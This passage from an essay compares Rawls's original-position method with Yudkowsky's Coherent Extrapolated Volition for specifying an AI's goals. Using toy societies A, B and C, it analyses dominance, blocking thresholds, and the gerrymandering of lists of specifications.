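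### Where Rawls's method stops being a guide

If nobody can avoid making substantive choices about the procedure, designers might as well make them openly, as Rawls did. But he had advantages that they will not have.

Rawls's choosers know less than he does, so he can follow their reasoning and tell whether they have made a mistake. The people in CEV would know more than the designers. If they pick C, the designers can't easily tell whether the procedure has failed or these people have noticed something the designers missed. If the designers revise the procedure whenever they disagree with its result, they will only get their own opinions back, which leaves little point in extrapolating.

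Rawls also argues for his verdict, so a reader who rejects his case for maximin can reject the conclusion. An AI would instead predict a verdict. Yudkowsky wants the output of extrapolation to be "a question of simple fact", and a prediction of what people would want could be accurate even if nobody today found their reasons for wanting it convincing. He thinks it would harm humanity for the AI to argue with us or display its reasoning, because we should invent our own philosophies. He also says a CEV would have no moral authority, and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

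That is a modest claim for such a powerful system, and it makes reflective equilibrium hard to apply. When Rawls's principles conflict with one of our convictions, his arguments may persuade us to give up the conviction. A bare prediction that we would someday give it up helps us less, and it also falls short of Rawls's publicity condition.

Finally, Rawls could correct himself. He changed his argument about savings in the revised edition, and no generation had lived under the 1971 version. Designers can revise an AI between tests or training runs, but once they set a CEV irrevocably in motion, any later changes depend on the CEV. They therefore have more reason to inspect its verdict carefully beforehand, but they also do more harm if they use the inspection to install their own views, since nobody may be able to remove them. Yudkowsky hopes that CEV would only give humanity a breathing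 space, and that direct votes would take over as people grew wise enough to decide for themselves.

### Acting only where the procedures agree

Designers who can't justify a single specification could run many and have the AI act only where they all give the same verdict. Suppose society now has incomes of 3, 11 and 11. Everyone in A has more than even the highest class does now, so A is better under every rule we have considered, whatever the probabilities or the choosers' caution. Chung calls the rule of choosing such an option the Principle of Dominance.

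Agreement like this could prevent some terrible mistakes. Carlsmith thinks his possible idealized selves may differ greatly, but that hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips.

But the specifications agree only that the old society should be replaced, and disagree about which of A, B and C should replace it. B and C also give every class more than the old society's 3, 11 and 11, so moving to any of the three would be an improvement. If the AI accepts any proposal that benefits every class, society moves to whichever of the three somebody proposes first. It then stays there, because every move between A, B and C makes at least one class worse off.

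Yudkowsky's idea of requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about has a similar weakness when there are only a few options. Suppose a quarter of the specifications is enough to block a society, but the AI needs three quarters to choose one. If one quarter blocks B and another blocks C, only A remains, so the two blocks have in effect chosen A, even if no more than half of the specifications favor it. This matters less in the situation Yudkowsky had in mind, where there are millions of possible futures and each block rules out only a narrow range of them.

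The AI could also leave the question to later generations and try to keep their options open. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as highly speculative, proposes that designers aim an AI at a constitutional mechanism instead of a final account of the good. The mechanism would preserve the people, institutions and spare resources that moral philosophy needs to keep developing, and guarantee a minimum of welfare to everyone who already matters morally.

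This seems wiser than trying to finish ethics before the AI starts. But the designers would have to set the minimum now, and its level could decide the dispute, as it did for the mixed principle. If they set it at an income of 4 and society is in C, a third of the population may live on 4 for as long as the philosophical work continues. The highest class would lose a good deal under any other answer, and each of its members has an income of 48 to spend on preventing one.

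### Who draws up the list?

Running many specifications gives a reliable result only if the list is good. The designers can change the result without directly picking a society, by switching from one tidy-looking list to another. Suppose they agree to use expected utility with equal chances but can't agree on a coefficient of risk aversion, so they try ten values and go with the majority. If they try every whole number from 0 to 9, society B wins six times, A three times and C once. If they go up in tenths from 0 to 0.9, C wins seven times and B three times.

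Requiring unanimity doesn't avoid the problem. If the list runs from 1 to 6, all the specifications agree on B, but adding either 0 or 7 breaks the agreement. If the designers admit every specification anyone suggests, including Dennis's, the specifications may not agree on anything. The designers therefore have to exclude some, and they need moral reasons for doing so.

Yudkowsky gives conditions under which an AI could search through several procedures without gerrymandering. It must search a small set, look only for a procedure under which people's wishes cohere, and stop at the first that is good enough. It must not force agreement where none exists, and a Last Judge must check that the answer makes sense. In his example, the AI varies how far it extrapolates, then tries the steps in a different order, and gives up if neither works.

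These conditions would keep designers from searching for a favorite outcome, but they don't help when several procedures produce agreement. Choosers who all follow maximin agree on A, and choosers who all maximize expected income agree on C. An AI that stops at the first procedure that produces agreement will pick A if the designers list maximin first and C if they list expected income first.

Kazeev and Phan face the same question about their fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They propose that developers publish each version of the limits with the reasons for it, and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge them. Designers could do the same with a list of specifications before running any of them. That would stop them from adding specifications after seeing the results, and outsiders could point out what was missing.

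But outsiders can predict results too. A member of the highest class in C who understood the arithmetic would argue for the coefficients from 0 to 0.9, and a member of the lowest class would want the ones from 7 upward. Publishing the list would let each see what the other had in mind, but they would still have to agree on it while knowing which class they belonged to.
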